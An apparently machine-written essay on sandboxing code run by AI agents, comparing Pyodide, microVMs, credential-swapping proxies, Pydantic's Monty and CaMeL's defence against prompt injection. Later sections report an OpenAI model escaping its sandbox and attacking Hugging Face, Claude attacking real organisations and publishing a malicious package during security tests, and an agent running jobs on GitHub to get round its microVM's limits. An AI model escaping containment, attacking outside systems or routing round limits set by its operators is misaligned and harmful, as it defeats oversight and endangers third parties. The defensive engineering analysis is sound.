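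There is probably a tradeoff between safety and latency here. Restarting Deno and Pyodide for each script stops one script from affecting the next, but an agent that runs many short scripts would spend much of its time waiting for startup. Keeping them running lets each script start quickly, but an earlier script may have tampered with the environment.

Pydantic's mcp-run-python started Deno twice, first with permission to write the packages to disk and then, for the untrusted code, with permission only to read them. This protected the packages but didn't address memory or tampering within the running process. Pydantic's replacement, Monty, supports far less of Python than Pyodide does, so missing packages can hardly have been the company's main concern.

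LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, also ran Pyodide inside Deno, in a product called LangChain Sandbox. LangChain promoted it at launch as needing neither Docker nor a remote service. The project page listed two limitations: each run took a few seconds to start, and code could not access files. The sales script would therefore have failed at `read_csv`. LangChain archived the project in January 2026 because nobody was maintaining it, and directed users to hosted sandboxes or services run by model providers.

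LangChain previously used Deno's runtime as a sandbox. One of the sandboxes it now supports uses virtual machines from the company behind Deno. LangChain's *Deno* describes how to run an agent's code in these Linux microVMs on Deno Deploy.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, added Pyodide and Deno to its agent framework smolagents in version 1.20.0. Hugging Face's *New in smolagents v1.20.0* recommended the combination to users who did not want to depend on Docker, but said this first version had known limitations. In May, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) still listed the combination. The page for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face's *smolagents*, lists only Docker and the hosted services E2B, Blaxel and Modal.

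Hugging Face does not appear to have explained why it removed Pyodide. At about the same time, it changed its documentation of the framework's built-in restricted interpreter. *Python code executors* for version 1.25.0 called the interpreter suitable for untrusted code, but a later edition warns that it is not a security sandbox. The developers had evidently become more careful about what they promised, but the warning concerns a different component, so it is only weak evidence of why they removed Pyodide.

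The fourth project, n8n, is a tool for automating office tasks. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, replaced its Pyodide-based Python node with ordinary Python in a separate process to improve security and performance.

Missing packages could still have mattered indirectly. If LangChain's sandbox had run everything users tried, more people might have used it, and LangChain might then have kept maintaining it. But the lack of file access and the slow startup would have put users off even if Pyodide had supported every package on PyPI.

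### The parts of Python that are hard to contain

Compatibility contributed to the safety problem. Pyodide's developers kept nearly all of standard Python so that existing packages would run. Standard Python lets a program inspect and change most of the objects in its interpreter, and compiled extensions work directly with the interpreter's memory. Pyodide also connects Python to JavaScript, which libraries such as `requests` use to reach the web. People have found ways to bypass limits that developers set inside Pyodide.

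Removing these features would make Pyodide easier to contain but would break packages that depend on them. Joe-E's designers faced the same choice with Java and gave up compatibility with most existing programs. Pyodide's developers kept the features, which was reasonable because they built it to run Python in web pages, which the browser already confines.

An operator can supply the missing boundary by running Pyodide inside a container or virtual machine. But either one can run ordinary Python, which is faster and supports more packages, so Pyodide then adds little for most server-side uses.

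WebAssembly remains a plausible basis for a sandbox. In June 2026 Willison judged it a much better candidate than embedding a JavaScript engine in Python, because its designers had planned for isolation and browsers had tested it for nearly a decade. His MicroPython sandbox runs in Wasmtime, without a JavaScript runtime. He reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of it, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a professional security review.

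### What the large providers run

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main products. Code on Claude.ai runs in gVisor containers, which Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, describes as short-lived. On a user's computer, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS, or Bubblewrap, a similar tool for Linux. Cowork runs a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows.

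The differences make sense given what each product needs from existing software. A programmer wants Claude Code to use the compilers and tools already on the machine, and an operating-system sandbox leaves them in place. Code on Anthropic's servers doesn't depend on those tools, so stronger isolation causes users fewer problems there. It is also more important there, because the code may run beside code from strangers. For people who want more protection, Anthropic publishes a guide that compares sandboxing single commands with using containers and separate virtual machines.

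According to Modal's *Best code execution sandbox for OpenAI Agents SDK*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents added support for seven hosted sandbox providers in April 2026, including E2B, Cloudflare, Vercel and Modal itself. Developers can also use Docker.

These companies do not seem to have published figures comparing the use of containers, microVMs and WebAssembly for agent code. Their products show what they expect developers to want, and several of them make money when developers choose a hosted sandbox. A developer who runs Pyodide in a web page doesn't need a hosted sandbox, so that use would not appear in the companies' sales.

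### Start-up time and other costs

The virtual machine's extra kernel might suggest that it starts more slowly than a WebAssembly program. For Python with packages, the published figures point the other way:

| Environment | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Bubblewrap | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Container, with or without gVisor | Under 100 milliseconds |
| MicroVM | 100 to 500 milliseconds |
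| Hosted sandbox that is already warm | Under 1 second |
| LangChain Sandbox (Pyodide in Deno) | A few seconds |

The first four figures come from *Agent Sandboxing* and are rough categories, not results of a single test. The last is LangChain's own. Providers can also shorten the wait by saving a running machine and waking it later. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Blaxel's machines wake from hibernation in less than 25 milliseconds. In the description of Monty that Willison quotes, Pydantic still gives the hundreds of milliseconds a container can take to start as a reason to avoid containers. The delay matters little for an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply, unless it runs many separate pieces of code.

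Hosted microVMs also cost money and have usage limits. Deno Sandbox, the microVM service that LangChain supports, charges for processor time, memory and storage, and limits each sandbox to 4 GB of memory and each session to 30 minutes. According to Modal, a competitor of E2B, E2B's Hobby plan allows one-hour sessions and 20 sandboxes at once, while its Pro plan allows 24-hour sessions and 100 sandboxes. A long data-processing job may therefore have to save its progress and resume, which an ordinary script does not do.

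A hosted service can also shut down, as Deno Sandbox will when Deno Deploy closes. An operator who runs containers directly avoids this risk but has to update the images and the host's kernel, set up the firewall and remove old containers.

Mistakes in this work can undo the isolation. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a security test and attacked Hugging Face. It also ran code in Modal sandboxes that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's platform and isolation had not failed.

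MicroVMs also have compatibility limits. Willison asked Claude Fable 5, running in the web version of Claude Code, to test smol machines, a product that creates small virtual machines. The model found that it was already inside a Firecracker microVM without nested virtualization, so it could not start another virtual machine there. Few agents need to do this, apart from those that test operating systems or other sandboxes.

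Passing data in and out of a sandbox can also be awkward. A program can pass a pandas table directly to a Python function in its own process, but a sandbox on another machine needs a copy. By default, smolagents sends the copy as JSON, a text format for simple data, and reports an error if an object can't be converted. Developers can allow pickle, Python's own format, which handles many more kinds of object. But a pickle can contain instructions that run when another program opens it, so Hugging Face recommends it only to people who fully trust the environment at the other end. A developer who turns it on to get rid of an error may let sandboxed code act on the host.

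### Named domains and substituted credentials

The spread of containers and microVMs could mean that capabilities have again failed to gain wide adoption. Inside a microVM, the sales script and its libraries still have ambient authority. Users of CMS on KeyKOS accepted the same arrangement, as did web developers who chose iframes over Caja. Even the company that built Deno's permission flags sold microVMs for running agents' code.

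On another reading, capabilities have moved to the boundary of the sandbox, where the host decides what to hand over. Deno Sandbox provides a good example. An operator could prepare the sales script's sandbox roughly like this, using an image that already contains pandas:

```python
with sdk.sandboxes.create(
    allowNet=["reports.example.com"],
    secrets={
        "API_TOKEN": {
            "hosts": ["reports.example.com"],
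            "value": os.environ["API_TOKEN"],
        }
    },
) as sandbox:
    ...  # copy in sales.csv and the script, then run it
```

The script then runs without any changes:

1. It reads `API_TOKEN` from its environment, as before, but gets a long meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
2. It puts the placeholder in the request's header and sends the request.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the request is going to a permitted host.
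4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and passes the request on.

A malicious library can read the placeholder too, but sending it to another server would achieve nothing. Anthropic says credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether by a user, a model or an attacker. Fly, another hosting company, has a tool that works the same way.

The placeholder is fairly close to a capability because it refers to one credential, is hard to guess and works only with the host the operator chose. The script also selects it by putting it in the header, so its use does not fit the 2003 definition of ambient authority. The list of permitted domains is less like a capability, since the script supplies an address as a string and the proxy checks it against a list that the script never mentions. Firewalls have worked this way for decades, and calling every such list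 a capability would leave the term with little meaning.

A proxy that replaces credentials can also cause compatibility problems. Web requests are normally encrypted, so the proxy usually has to decrypt them first, and the program must then trust a certificate from the proxy. The `requests` library has its own list of trusted authorities and may reject that certificate until the operator changes a setting. This takes much less work than building pandas for WebAssembly, and one setting in the image can serve many scripts.

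Willison tried a related design with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, and released it in November 2026. The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends each piece of code to a sandbox server, which offers a list of permitted hosts and credential replacement. The code therefore cannot reach the agent's own files and account details. Users can connect the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi to any of three such servers, because all three accept the same requests.

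The second reading fits the way operators now control a whole sandbox, and placeholders are an improvement on copying secrets into a container. But sandbox-wide control does not restore the control that Joe-E and Caja offered within a program, so pandas can still contact the reporting service. An operator could calculate the totals in one microVM and post them from another. Somebody would first have to split the script, and the second microVM would add another start-up and another copy of the data.

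Stronger isolation also makes security depend more on the code that communicates across the boundary. In October 2026 Willison described how the security firm Parameter Labs had found a way to take over ChatGPT accounts from a sandboxed iframe. Part of the surrounding page accepted messages without checking which frame had sent them. OpenAI fixed the fault. Programmers have to defend a proxy or a sandbox server as carefully as they had to defend the services that websites offered to Caja widgets.

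### Misusing permitted access

A microVM can block the sales script from contacting an unlisted server, but it cannot check whether the totals sent to a listed one are correct. A malicious release of pandas could change the figures before the script posts them, or use the placeholder to send false reports of its own. The proxy could not distinguish these from ordinary requests to the right address.

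The same applies when the agent itself makes a bad choice. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. Claude believed the systems it found were part of the exercise. In one case it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it before it was removed. The network allowed each of these connections, so Claude did not have to escape from anything.

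An agent can also use permitted access to get around a limit for a harmless reason. In Willison's test, Claude Fable 5 could not start a virtual machine, so it added a temporary job to his GitHub project and ran the tests on GitHub's servers, which allow virtual machines. This served Willison's purpose, and he called it creative. But the code ran outside the microVM that Anthropic had provided, and the agent needed only its ordinary permission to change the project.

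wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* (2026), a personal research note, observes that data left through a permitted path in both of the most serious incidents that Anthropic described. Shutting such paths would often stop the agent from doing its job. Anthropic also expects the possible damage to grow. A year before its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but such access had since become routine.

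The operator of the sales script could narrow its access further by closing the general connection and offering the `post_totals` function instead. That function could reject anything except one figure per month and limit how often the script reports. It still could not detect a plausible false figure, but an attacker could do much less with it. A person or the model would have to rewrite the script to call `post_totals` instead of `requests.post`.

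## Restricted languages when a model writes the program

The people who moved programs to KeyKOS, Joe-E or CloudABI had to keep existing code working, but a language model asked for monthly sales totals writes a few new lines. The agent runs them once, and often nobody needs them again. The model can easily change `requests.post` to `post_totals`, and if the runtime rejects `import pandas`, it can calculate the totals another way before the user notices.

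The best argument that agent runtimes will avoid the compatibility costs of older capability systems is that a model can rewrite its program when the runtime rejects it. In February 2026, when Monty did not yet support classes, Willison thought this hardly mattered for Monty's purpose, because a model that gets an error about classes can try again without them. Samuel Colvin, the founder of Pydantic, said in Talk Python's *Monty* (2026), a podcast interview recorded the same month, that in building Monty he had been amazed at how rarely models needed classes for this kind of work. Models can also do some of the porting that used to take programmers weeks.

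But even in a short program, a model has to try again each time it runs into a missing feature, and working around the interpreter takes effort away from the user's problem. How much this matters depends largely on how often it happens, and neither Willison nor Colvin gave figures.

### How Monty pauses a program

Pydantic built Monty mainly for what Cloudflare calls Code Mode. In ordinary tool calling, a model calls one function and gets the result before it chooses the next. Each full result goes into the model's context, even if the task requires only one number from that result. In Code Mode, the model writes a program that calls several functions and returns only what the task requires.

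Monty runs such a program as follows:

1. The host lists the values and functions that the program may use.
2. Monty parses the program and can check it against descriptions of those functions before running anything.
3. The program runs until it calls a host function. Monty then stops and gives the host the function's name and arguments.
4. The host decides whether to run the function, and returns a result or an error.
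5. Monty continues from the point where it stopped.

Requests for files work the same way. According to Pydantic's *monty-fs 0.0.21*, the interpreter contains no code for reading the host's files and can only describe the requested operation. Pydantic's *Filesystem Access* explains that, until the host provides some files, even checking whether a path exists raises an error. KeyNIX's keepers also stopped a program and answered its requests, but a keeper could look up any path in the file system, while Monty's host provides no files by default.

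The host can also save a paused program and continue it later. Colvin's example is a function that takes two days to return. The host can store the interpreter's state in a database, shut down the process and resume when the result arrives. Pydantic puts the saved state at a few kilobytes, compared with hundreds of megabytes for a microVM's memory. This is a benefit of writing a small interpreter from scratch, since the standard Python interpreter can't save a half-finished program.

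Monty also separates parts of a program in a way that Deno does not. By November 2026 a program could import a Python file from its working directory, if the host made that directory available. According to Pydantic's *Standard library modules*, code in the imported file can't call a host function by name. The main program has to hand it over first:

```python
import helpers
helpers.fetch = fetch
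```

A helper file that adds up sales could not post false totals unless the main program gave it `post_totals`. The helper could presumably still open files in any directory the host has provided, so the separation is incomplete.

Monty's isolation is weaker than a microVM's if the interpreter has a flaw. Each session runs in a worker process on the application's own machine, and code that escaped from the interpreter would have that process's privileges. Pydantic moved Monty into separate processes because Monty's parser can crash on a sum with tens of thousands of terms. The parser comes from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code. Ruff's developers decided that a command-line tool did not need to survive such input, so Pydantic had to contain the crash. This was a small compatibility cost of reusing a parser that was not designed for hostile input.

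### The sales script in Monty

The original script fails at `import pandas as pd`. Monty asks the host whether it has a module called `pandas`. If it has neither a module nor a file of that name, the program gets a `ModuleNotFoundError`. The model reads the error and might write this:

```python
import csv

totals = {}
with open("/data/sales.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        month = row["date"][:7]
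        totals[month] = totals.get(month, 0) + float(row["amount"])

post_totals(totals)
```

The host makes the sales directory available as `/data` and supplies this function:

```python
def post_totals(totals):
    requests.post(API_URL, json=totals,
                  headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + API_TOKEN})
```

`requests` now runs on the host, where it works as usual. If the host describes `post_totals` to the model at the start, the model doesn't need to try `requests`.

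The rewrite is short, but it behaves slightly differently. Pandas skips blank amounts when it sums a column, while `float("")` stops the program with an error, which is easy to fix. The date handling is more dangerous because it can fail without an error. The new version takes the first seven characters of each date, so `2026-05-03` becomes `2026-05`, but `05/03/2026` becomes `05/03/2`, and the script posts totals under meaningless headings. A careful model would look at the file first, but pandas has been refined through years of use on untidy files, and each rewrite loses some of those refinements.

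### Differences that cause no error

Rewriting after an error works best when the error comes early. Monty rejects unsupported syntax, such as `yield` or `del`, before it runs any code, so the model can safely start again. Its optional type checking also runs before the program and catches uses of functions missing from a supported module. Without type checking, the error comes only when the program reaches the missing function. If the program has already posted the totals by then, a second attempt may post them again. The host function has to allow for that, as it would if an ordinary script failed halfway.

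The model gets no help at all when Monty accepts a program and runs it differently. Pydantic's *Limitations* gives an example that could affect the sales script. Python lets a class define whether its objects count as true or false:

```python
class Totals:
    def __init__(self, months):
        self.months = months

    def __bool__(self):
        return len(self.months) > 0

totals = Totals({})
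if totals:
    post_totals(totals.months)
```

In standard Python, an empty set of totals counts as false, so the script posts nothing. Monty ignores `__bool__` and treats every such object as true, so the script posts an empty report. Monty also uses a different engine for regular expressions, the patterns programs use to search text. Willison's agent found in May that unsupported features generally failed cleanly, and Pydantic documents the cases it knows about where they don't. But a model would have to read that documentation before writing the program, since it wouldn't get an error in those cases.

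### Start-up times

Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives the company's own measurements, mostly from September 2026:

| Environment | New sandbox | Ten commands in an existing sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, with a worker process already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Python under WASI | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Hosted sandbox (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

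Monty clearly starts quickly. In February, when it still ran inside the application's own process, Pydantic reported a startup time of 0.004 milliseconds, so moving it to separate processes probably slowed it down. Pydantic measured most of the other new sandboxes only once, and it could not reproduce Daytona's advertised time of under 90 milliseconds.

The last column overstates Monty's advantage. Monty keeps variables between commands, but the other environments in Pydantic's test did not, so each new command had to repeat all the earlier ones. A developer can avoid this repetition by keeping a Python process running inside a container.

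These differences matter most to an application that runs many small programs for many users. In Pydantic's own demonstration, an agent using Monty took 9.1 seconds to compare the weather in two cities, so a container's 195-millisecond start-up time would have added about 2%.

### How the subset has grown

Monty gained a great deal of Python in nine months:

| | February 2026 | August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
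|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | None | Simple classes, without inheritance | Can inherit from other classes written in Python |
| `with` blocks | No | Yes | Yes |
| `match` statements | No | No | Yes |
| Standard library modules | A handful | 13 | About 30, most of them partial |
| `csv` module | No | No | Yes |
| Third-party packages | No | No | No |

The August column comes from Pydantic's *The Python Subset*. The `csv` module was missing then, so a model would probably have split each line of `sales.csv` at the commas. That works until a customer's name contains a comma, as in "Smith, Jones Ltd", which shifts every later value in the row by one column. Each module Pydantic adds removes some of the risk of such mistakes.

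Colvin said in February that Monty would have no principled boundary. He had decided against Starlark, a restricted language that resembles Python, because its designers were too disciplined about what they allowed. His own rule was to "give the LLM what it wants". For example, he imagined adding the `csv` module but leaving out `tomllib`, which reads TOML settings files, though Monty had both by November.

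He was firmer about third-party packages. To run pandas, Monty would have to reproduce the binary interface that compiled extensions rely on in CPython, the standard interpreter. Colvin thought that anyone who did that would be "basically back to CPython". Support for packages written entirely in Python is less distant, because Monty can already import some Python files, but it rejects the relative imports that many packages use to load their own modules.

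Some modules become easier to add as Monty supports more of Python, because Pydantic can copy their source code from the standard Python library instead of rewriting them in Rust. Three of Monty's modules, `colorsys`, `keyword` and `stat`, run copied code.

Colvin said that few people adopted alternative Python interpreters because users demanded near-perfect consistency with standard Python before they would switch. Monty avoids that demand because nobody is moving an application to it. But the more Monty resembles standard Python, the more a model will expect the rest to work, and the harder small differences will be to notice. Pydantic already keeps a page of known differences for almost every module, and will have to revise these pages as Python changes.

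### Substitutes for libraries

Pydantic planned to provide what it calls shims for popular libraries. A shim is a set of host functions that gives a program some of a library's abilities while the real library stays on the host. The libraries it named were `requests`, Polars (an alternative to pandas), the database DuckDB and Playwright, which controls a web browser.

Pydantic built one by hand for BeautifulSoup, a library for searching web pages. The sandboxed program passes a page's text to the host and gets back an object with the page's contents and methods such as `find`. When the program calls `find`, the host reads the text again with the real BeautifulSoup and returns another simple object. The Playwright version needed more work because reopening a browser page for every call would be too slow. The host keeps the real pages in a table and gives the program an object containing the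 page's number. Pydantic called this approach "uglier than it should be" and planned a more general one.

The designers of Joe-E and Caja started with an existing library and removed what was dangerous. A shim's author starts with nothing and adds functions, so forgetting a function only makes it unavailable. That is a better starting point, and it also takes less work because the author only has to add the few functions that models use.

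But a function that the author does include needs the same scrutiny as a tamed one, because it runs on the host with the host's access. DuckDB is a good example. A shim might accept any database query as text, which looks harmless if the database contains only sales. However, DuckDB's queries can also open files by name:

```sql
SELECT * FROM read_csv('/home/ana/salaries.csv');
```

Unless the author turns this feature off, a program with no file access of its own can read Ana's files through the database. A browser shim has a similar weakness, since an address can refer to a local file or to an administration page on the same machine. In both cases the program gains authority by supplying a string, as with `read_csv` in pandas and Java's `File`.

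In February Colvin had not decided how closely shims should follow the original libraries. An exact copy of the `requests` interface would let models write code they already know, but Pydantic would have to reproduce its oddities. A new, simpler function would be easier to maintain, and a model might use it just as well. Colvin said only tests could show which would work better.

Some libraries may be impossible to copy exactly. In November Monty let a host supply its own module for `import pandas`, but classes in that module normally became functions. A program could still create a table with `pd.DataFrame(...)`, but a check such as `isinstance(x, pd.DataFrame)` would fail unless the host treated the class specially. Colvin called the lack of libraries "the biggest challenge of Monty", and said he would like to fully support NumPy but could not.

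### Code Mode and MicroPython

A sandbox can restrict a program's access without restricting its language. Code Mode, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, takes this approach. It turns an agent's tools into TypeScript functions, and the model writes a program that calls them. The program runs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with no internet connection and only the objects the developer supplies. The model can use any JavaScript feature because Cloudflare used this existing engine instead of writing a new interpreter.

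Monty therefore lacks `yield` because of how Pydantic built it, and the capability approach does not require this omission. The lack of libraries is harder to avoid. A JavaScript package that opens files or connections would also fail under Code Mode unless the developer provided substitutes.

Willison's MicroPython sandbox lies between the two. It also lacks much of the standard library. But WebAssembly should contain a flaw in the interpreter, whereas code that escaped from Monty would reach a process on the host. WebAssembly also limits memory directly. Limiting processor time is less convenient, because Wasmtime counts operations in a unit called fuel. Willison set the limit at 20 million units but was not confident that this was right.

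The interpreter originally lost all its state after each run. To keep variables, Willison had the program inside the sandbox call a host function that waits until there is more code to execute. The interpreter therefore never exits, and an agent can define a function in one step and use it in the next.

### CaMeL's restricted Python

CaMeL uses a restricted language for a different purpose, which is to protect agents from prompt injection (Debenedetti et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). It divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program in a subset of Python. The other reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but can't call tools.

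An attacker might add a line to `sales.csv` instructing the agent to send the figures to a stranger. The model that writes the program never reads the file, so it can't follow the instruction. But the attacker might still change a value the program uses, such as an email address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call. If the address came from an untrusted file, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user, depending on the policy.

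In CaMeL, these records are called capabilities, but they are closer to labels, because holding one does not in itself give a program the right to do anything.

Restricting the language is better justified here than in Monty, because the interpreter has to follow each value through every operation to keep the records accurate. If the program passed a table to pandas, the interpreter could not track which inputs affected which results. It would have to treat every result as depending on every input, and the policy would then block many harmless actions.

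CaMeL also limits what the model that writes the program can learn from its errors. An error message may contain text from an untrusted file, so CaMeL has to withhold that text from the model. The model may then have to correct its program without seeing what went wrong.

On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks designed to test agents against such attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without its protection. An earlier version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Some failures follow from the design. For example, CaMeL can't plan properly if the user asks it to do the tasks listed in an email, because the planning model can't read the email.

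The gap of seven percentage points is a modest loss in exchange for strong protection, but it can't be attributed to the restricted language alone, because separating the two models and enforcing the policies also affect the result.

### Do models succeed as often in a smaller language?

Pydantic published one comparison with exact figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compare the weather in London and Paris using three tools, first with ordinary tool calls and then with a program in Monty:

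| | Tool calls | Program in Monty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 4 | 2 |
| Time | 12.2 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Input tokens | 4,100 | 3,300 |
| Output tokens | 480 | 493 |
| Cost | $0.019 | $0.017 |

These are single runs of one task, and Pydantic itself calls the saving modest. Colvin also mentioned tasks whose cost fell from about $2 to 4 cents. He explained that the outside services return very long answers, and a program can pick out the few values it needs before anything reaches the model.

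Both comparisons support writing programs in place of separate tool calls, but not using a restricted language, because the same program in a full Python container would have saved the same tokens. The weather program also needed only variables, function calls and `asyncio.gather`, so it did not test how well a model works around a missing feature.

A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and host functions, run its programs once in Monty and once in standard Python, and count completed tasks, failed attempts and tokens. No such test seems to be public. Pydantic's *Logfire sandboxes* comes closest, reporting that most of the company's Code Mode cases ran in Monty, while a few needed standard Python or a whole virtual machine. Pydantic has an interest in Monty, so its admission that some cases did not fit is credible. But Pydantic does not say how many cases it tried or how many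 attempts the successful ones took.

The evidence is therefore good enough to believe that models can write useful short programs in a subset of Python, but there is too little of it to show that the missing features make little difference. Their absence will rarely affect a model that calls three tools and formats a reply, but a model that has to fit a statistical model without NumPy may need many attempts to write code that a library would have supplied.

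### Agents that do the porting

Models may also reduce the cost of bringing existing software to a new platform. Willison's projects are the best-documented examples here:

- For the MicroPython sandbox, GPT-5.5 Pro found an experimental version of MicroPython for WASI, and OpenAI's Codex built a working prototype from the resulting notes. It connected the interpreter to host functions with 78 lines of C. The compiled file takes up 362 kilobytes.
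- For `luau-wasm`, Codex packaged the C++ code of the Luau interpreter for Pyodide and set up its automatic publication. Willison reports that this took "some iteration". The wheel is 276 kilobytes.
- In February, Claude Code compiled Monty to WebAssembly in two forms, one for use inside Pyodide and one for use directly in a web page, and wrote tests for both.

Willison is not a C programmer, so he probably would not have written the MicroPython connection himself. In that sense, the agents removed an obstacle that would have stopped the project. But all three programs are small and depend on little other software. Luau's developers designed it to be embedded in other software, and Willison already knew from an earlier experiment that it would compile. SciPy, which contains a lot of C and Fortran, would be a much harder test. Willison also chose which projects to write about and did not record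 the number of failed attempts or the total cost.

Someone still has to judge the result. Willison read the C code, asked two models to explain it and ran many tests, but he still released the sandbox as an alpha and would not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. WebAssembly makes the risk easier to accept, because he expects that a serious fault in the C code would at worst make the program fail.

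Monty itself is a larger example. Colvin built most of it in his spare time with Claude's help, and said he had not known how a bytecode interpreter worked before they wrote one. He thought the task suited a model unusually well because the training data includes many interpreters and covers how Python's functions should behave, and because the tests are easy to define. Pydantic has a model write test programs, runs each in both Monty and standard Python, and requires identical output, including error messages.

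Most porting has some of these advantages, because the old version shows what the new one should do and a test can compare their outputs. Taming has fewer of them, because no existing program shows which methods of a library are safe to expose. Colvin also warned that people announce what models achieve but not what they fail at, so published successes are a poor guide to how often such projects work.

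### When the user already has a program

A coding agent often has to work with code it didn't write. If a company asks an agent to fix a failing test in its sales application, the agent has to run the application with the company's version of pandas, its database driver and its test tools. It can't replace pandas with the `csv` module to suit the sandbox, because the company wants its existing application repaired. An error about a feature that Monty doesn't support wouldn't help the agent find the fault.

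Colvin accepts this limit. He said that Monty was meant for new code written by models, and that Pydantic was not trying to make it run existing Python code. The company places Monty just beyond ordinary tool calling in a range of options, followed by hosted sandboxes and then coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *agents need a sandbox not a desert*, which announces an online talk by Colvin, Pydantic argues that plenty of agents need no packages, command shell or complete computer. This is probably true of an agent that looks up an order and calculates a refund. But Pydantic also observed that people increasingly use coding agents for work other than coding, which gives them a full environment whether or not the task needs it.

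Pydantic's answer to the cases that did not fit Monty was to connect the same host functions to standard Python. In the interface it proposed, a developer changes one setting to move a program from Monty to a hosted container, where the program can install ordinary packages:

```python
async with logfire.sandbox(
    provider='modal', dependencies=['pandas'],
) as repl:
    await repl.feed_run(code, external_lookup={'post_totals': post_totals})
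```

The sales script could then use pandas and still post its result through `post_totals`, so the token would stay on the host. The developer would also have to block the container's direct network access, or the packages inside could send the figures elsewhere.
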